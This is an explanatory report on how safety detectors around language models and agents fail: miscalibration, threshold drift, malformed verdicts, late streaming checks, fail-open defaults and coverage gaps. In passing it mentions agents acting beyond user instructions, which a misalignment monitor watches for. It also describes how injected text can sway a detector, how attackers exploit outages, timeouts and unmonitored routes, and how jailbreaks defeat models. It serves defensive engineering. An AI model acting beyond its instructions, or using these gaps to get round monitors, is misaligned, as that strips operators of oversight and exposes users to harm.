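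A detector whose score is meant to be a probability is calibrated if about 71% of the items that score near 0.71 are harmful. A detector can rank harmful items above harmless ones almost perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Researchers commonly measure calibration error by sorting items into bands by score, finding the gap in each band between the average score and the actual share of harmful items, and averaging the gaps with more weight on fuller bands. The lowest average error among the guard models in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) was 0.0875, or nearly nine percentage points. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate models in the comparison but had less reliable confidence estimates.

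Calibration also depends on the mix of content. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a test set in which half the items are harmful, and only the mix changes when it goes live. Then

live odds of harm = score / (1 − score) × live ratio of harmful to harmless items

On the test set, a score of 0.71 means odds of about 2.4 to 1 that an item is harmful. If one live item in 1,000 is harmful, the odds fall to 2.4 to 999, a probability of about 0.2%. If the orchestrator's message to a reviewer describes such an item as "71% likely to be harmful", that description is badly wrong, even though the detector is working as it did in the test.

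A high-confidence verdict can still change when the input is reworded. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that paraphrasing changed fewer than 1% of six guard models' high-confidence safe verdicts, but between 36% and 75% of their high-confidence unsafe verdicts. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found much less sensitivity. Rewording in English changed its detectors' verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points more than their own noise. It tested different and mostly newer models, which may explain the difference.

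### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

If a pipeline only compares a detector's scores with a threshold, the scores don't have to be probabilities, but the threshold must flag about the same share of live traffic as it did in testing. Cunningham and colleagues set three Anthropic systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of live queries.

All three refusal rates were below the target, which is better for users than being above it, and none was very far from it. But the system with separate input and output classifiers refused about twice as often as the exchange classifier or the cascade of two exchange classifiers. The cascade's rate depends partly on its first stage, which filters what reaches the calibrated classifier. The live traffic probably also differed from WildChat in ways that affected each classifier differently.

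The shift can be much larger. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for seven models that judge images and text, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The average rate was between 5% and 6% on new items from the same benchmark, depending on the method, but between 17% and 20% on a different benchmark. Rescaling the scores to improve calibration didn't solve the problem. If the rescaling keeps the items in the same order, the equivalent threshold moves with the scores and flags the same items. In one such check, none of 127,428 decisions changed.

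*UniGuard* (2026) tested a detector that decides items when it is confident and passes the rest to a human or a stronger model. The confidence threshold was set so that an ordinary version of the detector would decide at least 80% of development items itself. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, that version decided only 34% to 42%, so the share of items waiting for review would have roughly tripled. A version trained to give calibrated confidence, with its threshold set the same way, decided substantially more items itself.

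A detector's false-alarm rate can vary between test sets even when it has no threshold. The detector gpt-oss-safeguard returns a label with no score. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* lists its false-alarm rate in the any-guardrail library as 10% on one public test set and 44% on another.

### Replacing a detector and keeping the threshold

The same library gives every detector's verdict a common format. According to *Types*, another page of its documentation, this lets applications "swap guardrails without changes". The format has separate fields for scores, categories and severity, which prevents some confusion. But the numbers in those fields may mean something different after a swap, even if the code still runs.

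Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, 500 of them harmful, and blocks anything scoring 0.7 or more. Its developers then install a new detector that separates harmful from harmless content better but tends to give lower scores.

| Detector and threshold | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector, 0.7 | 450 | 50 | 1,000 |
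| New detector, 0.7 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| New detector, 0.4 | 475 | 25 | 1,000 |

With the old threshold, the better detector misses four times as many harmful exchanges as the old one did. The developers may think the change succeeded, because complaints about wrongful refusals fall by 80% and nobody complains about a miss. If the new detector tended to give higher scores, the service would refuse more harmless requests and the developers would probably notice within hours.

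They can avoid the mistake by running the new detector in the background on recent traffic and choosing the threshold at which it flags the same share as the old one. They should then check the new detector's recall on a stored set of known attacks, since two detectors can flag the same share of traffic but different items. They should do the same for any second threshold that decides which items go to another detector.

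### Replies the software can't read

A guard model that writes its verdict as text can produce text that isn't a valid verdict. *ThinkGuard* (2025) shows Llama Guard 2 appending repeated and contradictory labels, and a related model adding unrelated political content. In the tests by Weng and colleagues, 55 of 300 items were unusable for Gemini 3 Flash because its replies didn't follow the requested data format, even after retries. The researchers had requested the format in the prompt but hadn't enforced it with software.

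The orchestrator's code for reading replies can fail too. A program that searches for the word "safe" will find it inside "unsafe". One that searches a safety reasoner's whole output for "violation" may find it in "this is not a violation". any-guardrail therefore tells gpt-oss-safeguard to end its reply with one of two fixed words, and blocks the content if it finds neither. Mend's *Error handling* describes the opposite default, in which the request continues if a guardrail fails to run.

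Even a readable reply can lose meaning when software condenses it. WildGuard's output has separate labels for a harmful request, a harmful response and a refusal. According to the library's *WildGuard* page, a single field marks the exchange as invalid if either the request or the response is harmful. An orchestrator that relies only on this field could replace a correct refusal of a harmful request with an error message, or count it as a failure of the general model.

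Detectors built on general-purpose models can also refuse to give a verdict, because they have learned to avoid harmful material and a moderation pipeline sends them a lot of it. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of their cases, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model 4.0%, and the larger one 0.5%. Their accuracy scores exclude refusals, so an operator who relied on those scores would overestimate how many usable verdicts to expect. An orchestrator that checks only for the word "unsafe" may let content through when the detector replies "I can't help with that".

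### Text that addresses the detector

A detector that is a language model reads its instructions and the content as one sequence of tokens. The content comes from strangers and may include sentences that look like instructions. The detector should judge those sentences, but it may follow them instead, and then whoever wrote the content has influenced the verdict.

Developers train models to give the operator's messages priority over the user's, but the models don't always do so. OpenAI instructed its models not to output a certain phrase, then tried to trick them into it with user messages. When the instruction came from the developer, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model followed it in 78.9% of tests and the smaller one in 43.9%. The ordinary gpt-oss models they came from did better, at 90.9% and 66.1%, and OpenAI doesn't know why. These tests used a chat setting, so they don't measure how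 often content could change a moderation verdict, but they show that training a model for safety classification doesn't by itself make it better at ignoring instructions in the text it reads.

One defence is to constrain the detector's output so that the software accepts only tokens that fit a fixed format, which gpt-oss-safeguard supports. This prevents rambling and malformed replies, but the content being checked can still push the detector toward the wrong permitted label. The constraint also makes the detector pick a label when it would otherwise have refused to answer, so the format should include an option such as "no verdict".

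A pipeline can also mark which part of the detector's input is data. gpt-oss-safeguard uses separate messages for the policy and the content, and AprielGuard puts the text under review inside a special pair of tags. The model learns what these markers mean in training, and no other software enforces them, so they are not a security boundary.

Developers can also choose a detector that generates no text, such as a probe. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents another, ResponseGuard, which processes the request, the response and any image in one pass and computes a single probability of harm. It can't refuse or return a malformed label. On harmful responses, it scored an F1 of 77.3, compared with 76.6 for a larger detector that writes out its reasoning, and it was about 150 times as fast. On harmful requests, the reasoning detector scored higher, 78.7 to 75.9,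 mainly because of image-only tests. Attackers can still manipulate a detector that generates no text by searching for wording that lowers its score, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated attacker did with a probe.

The operator gives up the written explanation, which may be less useful than it appears. When Na had the reasoning detector write a new explanation for the same text, the verdict changed only 2.5% of the time, which suggests that the reasoning often follows a decision already made. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented details, such as rules that aren't in the policy. A reviewer should check an explanation against the content before relying on it.

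### Whether yes or no is enough

A two-way verdict forces the detector to choose even when the right answer depends on information it doesn't have. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) adds a third option for AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Before each action, such as deleting a file, a four-billion-parameter detector returns "execute", "ask" or "refuse". "Ask" means the action is acceptable in principle, but the user should confirm it because their intention or the target is unclear.

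The detector produces a probability for each verdict. If "refuse" is the most probable, the action stops. Otherwise the orchestrator compares only the other two:

execute if P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)) ≥ threshold; otherwise ask

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for execute, 0.3 for ask and 0.2 for refuse. The ratio is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625, so the action goes ahead with a threshold of 0.5 but needs confirmation with a threshold of 0.68. Changing the threshold can't override a refusal.

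Chen and colleagues trained the detector on steps from real business software, including code hosting, health records and a password manager. On 1,436 test steps, it chose the right verdict 91.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models. The detector asked unnecessarily on 5.1% of the steps it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. Opus's rates were 13.5% and 14.8%. DeepSeek-V3 rarely asked unnecessarily, but it executed 57.8% of the steps that needed a question.

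The comparison gives Safety Sentry an advantage, since the general models had no training on the task and the test steps came largely from the same software as the training data. On an email service absent from the detector's training data, its lead over Opus shrank, with scores of 85.4% and 80.8%, and it asked unnecessarily 16.5% of the time. The best threshold ranged from 0.38 for a ticketing system to 0.78 for the password manager, so thresholds still need tuning for each service even with a third verdict.

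In misuse moderation, a user asked to resolve an uncertain verdict may be the attacker, who will simply confirm the request. The verdict has to go to someone else, such as a reviewer, or to a stronger detector. The middle label also needs a precise definition so that the orchestrator can tell whether to ask the user. In *Safety Sentry*, it marks a missing fact that the user can supply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a "controversial" label for content on which safety policies differ, so the operator has to make a policy decision and asking the user won't help. In *UniGuard*, deferral means that the detector lacks confidence, so the case should go to a better detector, which may resolve it, rather than to the user.

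## Whether the verdict arrives in time and is acted on

Even a correct and readable verdict prevents harm only if the detector runs on the exchange, the verdict arrives before the harm is done, and the orchestrator acts on it.

Suppose a company's general model writes 1,000 harmful answers and its detector never makes a mistake. If 100 of the answers come from an internal tool that isn't connected to the detector, the detector checks 900. If 45 of those verdicts arrive after the user has read the answer, 855 arrive in time. If the orchestrator logs 55 of those without blocking the answers, because one server was left in test mode, it blocks 800. A fifth of the harmful answers reach users, although the detector's recall is 100%. If every server had been in test mode, all 1,000 would have reached them.

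### How much text a late verdict lets through

In synchronous checking, the orchestrator holds content back until the verdict arrives. In asynchronous checking, it releases the content at once and intervenes later if the verdict is bad. If the general model writes 80 tokens a second and the verdict comes 1.5 seconds late, 120 tokens reach the user, which is about 90 English words. In general,

tokens exposed = tokens per second × delay in seconds

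The delay runs from the first harmful word to the moment the stream stops. It includes the time to collect enough text to judge, the detector's computing time and the time to send data across the network. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 took 29 milliseconds per input and GuardReasoner took 792. Computing time alone would let through about two tokens with Llama Guard 3 and about 63 with GuardReasoner. A faster general model makes the same detector less protective. At 240 tokens a second, a delay of 1.5 seconds lets 360 tokens through.

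Customers of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models, can choose an asynchronous filter. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, text then appears without waiting for the filter, and the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is roughly 250 tokens, or three seconds of writing at 80 tokens a second. In one of Microsoft's sample streams, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the notice that stops the answer applies to nearly 1,000 characters already sent. Microsoft tells developers using this mode to remove flagged text from the screen themselves. It also warns that its copyright protection for customers may not apply to material flagged after release.

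Removing text from the screen helps a user who never wanted to read it, but does much less to prevent misuse. The text has already reached the user's device, and someone who wants harmful instructions can record them as they arrive.

Some checks begin only when the answer is complete. Portkey, a company whose software routes requests to many AI models, describes one such setup in *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions*. On streamed requests, Portkey collects the full response, runs the checks after the stream has ended and sends the results as one more message. Its server doesn't block, retry or reroute anything, so the developer's application has to, and by then the user may have finished reading the answer. A check this late can still support a review of the user's account.

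### What buffering costs

The orchestrator checks a streamed answer synchronously by buffering each chunk of text, running the detector on it, and releasing it if it passes. The user has to wait for the first chunk to fill and be checked. Later chunks arrive steadily if the general model keeps writing during each check and each check finishes before the next chunk is full.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for connecting detectors to language models, lets developers choose the chunk size and how much of the previous chunk to include for context. The defaults in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* are 200 tokens per chunk with 50 carried over, and one of its examples uses 50 tokens per chunk with 20 carried over. The table applies both settings to a 1,000-token answer generated at 80 tokens a second. Each chunk is checked before it is sent, and each check takes 0.3 seconds.

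| | First text appears after | Checks | Most text the detector receives at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 12.8 seconds | 1 | 1,000 tokens |
| Chunks of 200, with 50 carried over | 2.8 seconds | 5 | 250 tokens |
| Chunks of 50, with 20 carried over | 0.9 seconds | 20 | 70 tokens |

Small chunks shorten the wait but give the detector less context. In the lower two rows, instructions spread over 600 tokens never fit into one check. Anthropic's exchange classifier avoids this by reading the prompt and the whole answer so far, which takes more computation. Small chunks also require more checks, and therefore create more chances for a false alarm, as happens when a long input is split into pieces.

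NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, across 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. But the streaming runs used a setting that sends each chunk before checking it, so the comparison doesn't show how much time users would still save if each chunk had to pass the check first.

Once a developer turns on streaming with output checks, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails by default sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the detector then flags a chunk, the stream ends with an error, but the user already has that chunk. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the guardrails for Amazon's model-rental service, Bedrock, scan every chunk before release by default. Developers can switch to an asynchronous mode, which blocks only the chunks that follow a detection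 and can't mask sensitive information. Azure OpenAI also buffers and checks output by default. A developer who moves a chatbot from Bedrock to NeMo Guardrails and uses the default settings in both would therefore start sending output before it is checked.

By default, OpenAI's open Guardrails library finishes all checks before the user gets an answer. With streaming turned on, the answer goes out immediately while the output checks run alongside it, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating content may briefly appear. Turning on streaming to make a chatbot feel faster therefore also affects safety. OpenAI's own pipeline for Astra avoids delaying every answer by pausing the stream only when an activation classifier raises an alarm.

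### Asynchronous checks on a model that can act

When the general model works as an agent, the delay has to be measured in actions. An agent that calls a tool every half second will make three more calls if the verdict comes 1.5 seconds late. One of them might send an email or delete a database, which a later verdict can't undo.

Waiting for a verdict delays an agent relatively little, at least with small classifiers. Microsoft estimates that each point at which its guardrails intervene adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, and the pipeline checks each call and each result, along with the user's request and the final answer. Those 42 checks add between 2.1 and 4.2 seconds to a task that may run for minutes. A monitor that reads a long record of the agent's reasoning would take longer. In that case, a developer could make only irreversible calls wait for the verdict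 and let the agent read files or search the web in the meantime.

Astra's misalignment monitor checks for actions beyond the user's instructions. OpenAI chose to run it asynchronously, while the agent works, and it can pause or end a conversation when it detects a potentially serious problem. OpenAI concedes that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes". OpenAI treats Astra's training as the main protection and the monitor as an additional layer.

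### When no verdict arrives

Detectors time out, crash and lose their network connections. The orchestrator then has to proceed without a verdict, and several of the large cloud services let the content through, according to their documentation.

If Azure OpenAI's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The application still receives an ordinary answer and HTTP status 200, the code for success. The only sign of the failure is an error object in the filter results, with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application that reads only the status code and the answer will therefore treat the text as if it had been filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object.

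Google's screening service, Model Armor, behaves similarly when it guards Gemini models on Google's agent platform. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Some configuration mistakes instead make the request fail, for example when the platform routes it to a region that lacks the screening template named in the request. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool company Promptfoo, concludes that a successful response without a block signal doesn't prove that the screening ran. It recommends logging skipped checks separately from clean verdicts.

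| | Streamed answers | If the detector can't run |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Checks each chunk before release by default; asynchronous filter optional | The request completes unfiltered, with an error object in the results |
| Google Cloud, Model Armor | Integration covers only the "generateContent" method, which Promptfoo describes as non-streaming | The platform skips the check and continues |
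| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | Checks chunks before release by default; asynchronous mode optional | The streaming documentation specifies no behavior |
| NVIDIA, NeMo Guardrails | Sends each chunk before checking it by default, once streaming is on; check-first optional | The streaming documentation specifies no behavior |

Developers who use either of the last two have to find out by testing, for example by disconnecting the detector in a trial deployment and sending the deployment a known harmful item.

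The names of the settings can also mislead. Engineers usually call a device fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a harmless state, like a railway signal that turns red when it loses power. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, "fail-safe" is the default mode for handling a check that fails to run. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the system then continues and reports that the check found no violation. Developers have to switch on the stricter alternative, "fail-secure", which raises an error. OpenAI's example of a failed check is an invalid model name. Unlike a brief outage, a mistyped name stays wrong until someone corrects it, so in the default mode it could disable a detector for months while every result looked clean.

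### The case for failing open and the case for failing closed

The case for failing open is that nearly all traffic is harmless. The service in the first section handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A ten-minute outage affects about 6,900 exchanges, on average fewer than one of which is harmful. If the general model wrongly complies with 5% of harmful requests, failing open would release about one harmful answer every 29 outages. Failing closed would block all the exchanges in every outage.

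Whether that is worth it depends on how bad one harmful answer is. Leaving aside the detector's own mistakes, failing closed is the better choice if

cost of a harmful answer / cost of a wrongful refusal > (1 − h) / (h × g)

where h is the harmful share of traffic and g is the share of harmful requests that the general model answers. With h at 0.01% and g at 5%, the right-hand side is about 200,000. An insult that slips past a profanity filter is hardly 200,000 times as bad as a refused question, while usable help with a nerve agent plainly is.

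The case for failing closed is stronger when someone is trying to get past the detector, because average traffic is then a poor guide to what the pipeline will receive while the detector is unavailable. An attacker who notices an outage can send harmful requests while it lasts, and one who can cause timeouts doesn't have to wait for an outage. If the harmful share rises to 1% during that time, the ratio needed to justify failing closed drops from 200,000 to about 2,000.

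Timeouts also occur without any outage. If a pipeline handles a million exchanges a day and 0.1% of verdicts miss the deadline, failing open passes 1,000 exchanges a day unchecked. The unchecked exchanges probably aren't a random sample, since a language model takes longer to read a long input, and detectors already do worse on long conversations. A longer deadline reduces the number of missed verdicts but makes everyone in a synchronous pipeline wait when the detector is slow. Retrying helps with isolated faults. If 1% of calls fail independently, a single retry leaves one in 10,000 without a verdict, but in an outage the retry fails too.

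A service can fail closed for questions about pathogens and fail open for mild insults, although it needs some working component to tell them apart. It can also call a backup detector, or send unchecked requests to a less capable general model.

Some intermediary software lets operators choose whether to fail open or closed. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Azure Content Guardrails Policy* describes a component that checks messages between AI agents with Microsoft's safety service. It returns code 403 for a violation and, if the operator has disabled failing open, code 503 when the safety service can't be reached. The separate codes let an operator distinguish a bad message from an unavailable detector. LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many models, can block requests when Google's Model Armor returns an error, including network and quota errors. Model Armor can therefore fail open through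 Google's own integration and closed through LiteLLM.

### Failures that come and go

Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) describes intermittent failures in the detection of unsafe topics by a product that screens traffic to AI applications. Cloudflare, which runs a network that carries and filters traffic for many websites, began investigating at 16:31 UTC on October 27, 2026, and was working on a fix three minutes later. The notice concerns only that detection feature and reports no outage of the applications behind it. The incident shows that a detector can fail for part of the traffic while the service around it stays up. It isn't evidence that harmful content got through, because the notice doesn't state whether requests passed or failed when detection did.

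Intermittent failures are harder to notice than complete ones. If 5% of calls to a detector fail, ten test requests in a row will still all succeed about 60% of the time. Comparing the number of verdicts with the number of exchanges works better. A service with 1,000,000 exchanges a day handles about 700 a minute, so a 5% failure rate leaves about 35 a minute without a verdict, and an orchestrator that compares the counts can raise an alarm within a minute or two. The comparison also lets the pipeline check one part of the trust assumption, though it can't detect a fault that returns "safe" in place of an error.

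### Traffic that the detector doesn't cover

Even a detector that works perfectly may not run on all traffic, because coverage often depends on which interface a request comes through. OpenAI discloses this in some detail for Astra's misalignment monitor.

| Route to Astra | Monitored? | What can happen after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Yes | The system can pause or end the conversation; in some cases the user can review the actions and resume |
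| Responses API, with persistent reasoning or a continuous connection | Yes | The system can stop the conversation, and the developer can't resume it |
| Responses API, with neither | Yes, but each request separately | The customer can receive an alert; the system can't pause the conversation automatically |
| Chat Completions API | No | Nothing |

OpenAI leaves out the last route because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there, which limits what it could do unsupervised. On the third route, the monitor may detect a problem it can't stop, so protection depends on whether the customer has set up alerts and how quickly somebody responds. Businesses can collect these alerts in one place for their security teams. Because of OpenAI's privacy commitments, an alert doesn't always include a detailed explanation, so the person responding may have to work out what the agent did.

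Google Cloud's Model Armor integration with the agent platform doesn't screen PDFs and other uploaded documents, so developers have to send those to Model Armor separately. Model Armor's "floor settings" define a minimum level of protection for a whole project, but a single request can override them by specifying its own template.

In Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building agents, the guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on its underlying model. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that checks for violence in the user's message and the final answer but has no such control for tools, so nothing scans what the agent sends to a tool or what comes back. Foundry's guardrails also apply only to agents built with its own agent service, so a company that registers an agent built elsewhere can't assume it has the same protection.

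### Verdicts that nobody enforces

Many detectors have a mode that reports violations without blocking them. Operators need it to measure false alarms before they start refusing people, as Anthropic did in its shadow deployment. The risk is that nobody turns on blocking afterwards. In Model Armor, adding the Gemini integration to the floor settings with Google's standard command selects this inspect-only mode by default, and turning on blocking takes a second command. Foundry likewise lets operators choose, for models, whether to only annotate flagged content or also block it. An operator can check that blocking is on by sending a known harmful test item along the same route as live traffic and confirming that nothing comes back.

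### What a blocked request looks like to the developer's software

When a cloud provider enforces the verdict, the developer's application still has to recognize the block, and the signals differ between services. Azure OpenAI returns HTTP status 400, an error code, when it blocks a prompt, but if it filters the general model's answer, it returns 200 with a note that the content filter ended the generation.

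The Claude API reports a block by its safety classifiers as a normal response, with status 200, the stop reason "refusal", and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the block comes before Claude has written anything, the content is empty, and an application that checks only for error codes may show its user a blank reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss these blocks, and that a refused request in a large batch counts as "succeeded". Claude's own refusals arrive as ordinary text with no special stop reason, so a team that wants to know how often its users are turned away has to count both these and the classifier blocks.

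If a block interrupts an answer, developers should discard the partial text, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic's servers end the stream but can't clear the user's screen, so an application that ignores the stop reason leaves the partial answer on display. The application must also remove or rephrase the message that triggered the block, or clear the conversation. Otherwise, even a harmless next question will probably cause another refusal.

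Developers who use the API must set up any fallback to another model themselves. For most models with these classifiers, they can have Anthropic's servers choose the replacement based on the flag's category, or they can list up to three models to try in order. Claude Haiku 5.5 lacks these server-side options, so the developer's own software must retry the request with another model.

A configured fallback can fail when traffic is heavy. If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the server doesn't try it and returns the original refusal, so the system fails closed and the user gets no answer from either model. Anthropic therefore advises developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the refusals they expect. If the requested model is overloaded, the API returns that error without trying the fallback, because only a classifier's decision triggers the switch.

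## How much each component leaves to the other

A pipeline can deliver every verdict on time and still release harmful answers if the developers of each component expected the other component to stop those answers. Some sharing of the work is sensible, because users get frustrated if the general model refuses everything doubtful or the detector flags it. Developers therefore relax one component where the other is strong. This relies on the division-of-labour assumption, which is that each component covers the harms the other leaves to it.

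### How two reasonable changes can leave a gap

Suppose a pipeline receives 100 harmful requests that look like ordinary technical questions about handling a toxin. The general model answers 30% of them, and the detector misses 20%. If the two fail independently on these requests, six harmful answers reach users.

The general model's team then learns that the model is turning away working chemists, and retrains it to answer 80% of such requests. With the existing detector behind it, 16 harmful answers get out, which the team accepts. The detector's team has heard from the same chemists and narrows the detector, which now misses 80% of harmful answers. In a test with the old general model, 24 harmful answers get out. Once both changes are live, 64 harmful answers get out.

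| Harmful answers released, out of 100 requests | Original detector | Narrowed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original general model | 6 | 24 |
| Relaxed general model | 16 | 64 |

Both teams tested their changes, but each used a version of the other component that was about to be replaced.

Real pipelines divide the work in similar ways. OpenAI uses a misuse monitor to block some dual-use help that GPT-6 Astra isn't trained to refuse, such as help with the graduate student's virus experiment. If OpenAI narrowed the monitor to allow that help, Astra's training would not make up for it. The monitor covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so another detector has to catch any jailbreak about violence that gets past Astra. Anthropic likewise trained the detectors around Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

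OpenAI accepts that each layer will sometimes fail. In biology, it is less worried about a single answer slipping past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's method, illustrates the same idea with a simple model. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, but a jailbreak or a coverage gap like the one in the table may well help the attacker at one step and again at the next.

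### What the general model stops without help

OpenAI runs some of its tests with the production safeguards off, which measures how much the general model contributes without them. The first three rows below come from a biology test set that OpenAI drew from synthetic data, red-teaming and live traffic. The other rows come from jailbreak prompts written by attacker models.

| Model alone | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
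|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, severe biology requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe responses, dual-use biology requests | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign biology requests wrongly refused | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Jailbreaks refused, high-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Jailbreaks refused, severe biology | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Jailbreaks refused, moderate violence | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
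| Jailbreaks refused, cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to most harmful biology requests in the first set but refused very few of the jailbreaks, so the classifiers had to provide nearly all the protection against prompts like those. Astra's training provides much more of that protection.

Because OpenAI aimed the jailbreaks at earlier models, these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic and can make an older model look far worse than it is. If an attacker model writes 10,000 prompts and the older model refuses 99% of them, a test set made from the 100 that worked would give that model a refusal rate near zero. A successor could do much better on those 100 prompts and still have weaknesses of its own that the set wasn't built to find.

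The division of labour can shift between versions. In cybersecurity, OpenAI concentrated on the classifiers for GPT-5.6, then did more work on the model itself for Astra. The model's own refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks therefore barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose by more than 30 points with Astra. In biology, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused far fewer benign requests than GPT-5.5, but its rates of safe responses to severe and dual-use requests each fell by 1.5 points. Relaxing a model because it had stronger classifiers behind it would likely produce a similar pattern, though the figures don't establish that OpenAI did this deliberately.

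A 97.3% refusal rate still leaves attacks for the detectors to catch, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt over several turns are stricter, counting the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help on every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests too. But the general model cannot ban a persistent user, so account monitoring has to handle that.

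### Why model tests and pipeline tests can't be subtracted

In SecureBio's test with the safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. Subtracting each model's own refusal rate from its pipeline's rate doesn't reliably show how much the detectors contributed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, using the high-risk biology jailbreaks, the difference is 66.2 − 5.8, or about 60 percentage points. For Astra, it is 82.9 − 97.3, or about −14 points, which would mean that adding detectors made the system refuse less. Detectors that can only block answers can't have that effect on a fixed set of requests.

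The subtraction isn't valid because the two tests measure different things. OpenAI used jailbreaks, while SecureBio chose its own requests, some of which OpenAI's policy may allow. The grading differs too, since SecureBio also counts evasive answers as refusals. SecureBio noted that the GPT-5.6 Sol answers it didn't count as refusals varied substantially in risk. The 17.1% of requests that Astra didn't refuse is therefore not the share that produced dangerous help.

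To isolate each component, testers would have to run three tests with the same requests and grading: the general model with the detectors off, the detectors around a helpful-only model (one trained to be useful but not to refuse harm), and the whole pipeline. Suppose that of 100 harmful requests, the general model alone stops 70, the detectors alone stop 80, and the whole pipeline stops 90. The detectors then add 20 to what the model stops, and the model adds 10 to what the detectors stop. Either component would have stopped the other 60 by itself. Because of this overlap, neither component has a single share of the 90, and testers should report both additions.

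OpenAI gave SecureBio most of what such a test needs for its work on Astra: a helpful-only version, an ordinary version that SecureBio tested with the classifiers off, and two versions with safeguards. SecureBio later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers on and off, and found a gap in the model's own refusals that the classifiers had masked.

### Whether the classifiers matter most

Cunningham and colleagues believe that a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on its classifiers. They base this on an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who ran a random 10% of the queries from a bounty program against several configurations. Sharma and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer scored at least half as high for detail as a helpful-only model's answers.

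| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse harm | about 14% |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Training the model to refuse removed about an eighth of the successful attacks, and the two classifiers removed about 96% of the rest. Attack success rates were low even for the helpful-only model, probably because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so the answers often lacked the information the attackers wanted.

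The classifiers in this experiment were also impractically strict, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude's public site. But an improved system that wrongly refused only about 1.7% of the traffic let even fewer of the attacks through, so the strictness doesn't account for the result. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used a large set of chemical-weapons jailbreaks that all worked on a helpful-only model. Safety training alone stopped 14% of them. Adding classifiers that raised refusals on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points increased that to 95%.

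There is good evidence that classifiers provided most of the protection for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that doesn't mean they always will. If failures are independent, halving the general model's failure rate helps as much as halving the detector's. The classifiers contributed more in Anthropic's experiment because refusal training had barely lowered the model's failure rate. OpenAI's training lowered its model's failure rate from 94.2% to 2.7% on one set of jailbreaks, although that set was designed to defeat the older model.

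The experiment also didn't test the helpful-only model behind the classifiers, so it can't show how much refusal training adds once the classifiers are in place. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol would make a useful comparison because OpenAI released them with the same set of safeguards. By itself, GPT-6 Sol refuses 85.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 5.8%. Attacking both complete pipelines in the same way would show how much a better general model improves the whole pipeline.

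Until someone runs such a test, Anthropic's comparisons between generations warrant some caution. Its strongest detector design guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the oldest guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. If the newer model was also harder to jailbreak, that may account for part of the improvement.

### What a new version does to a probe

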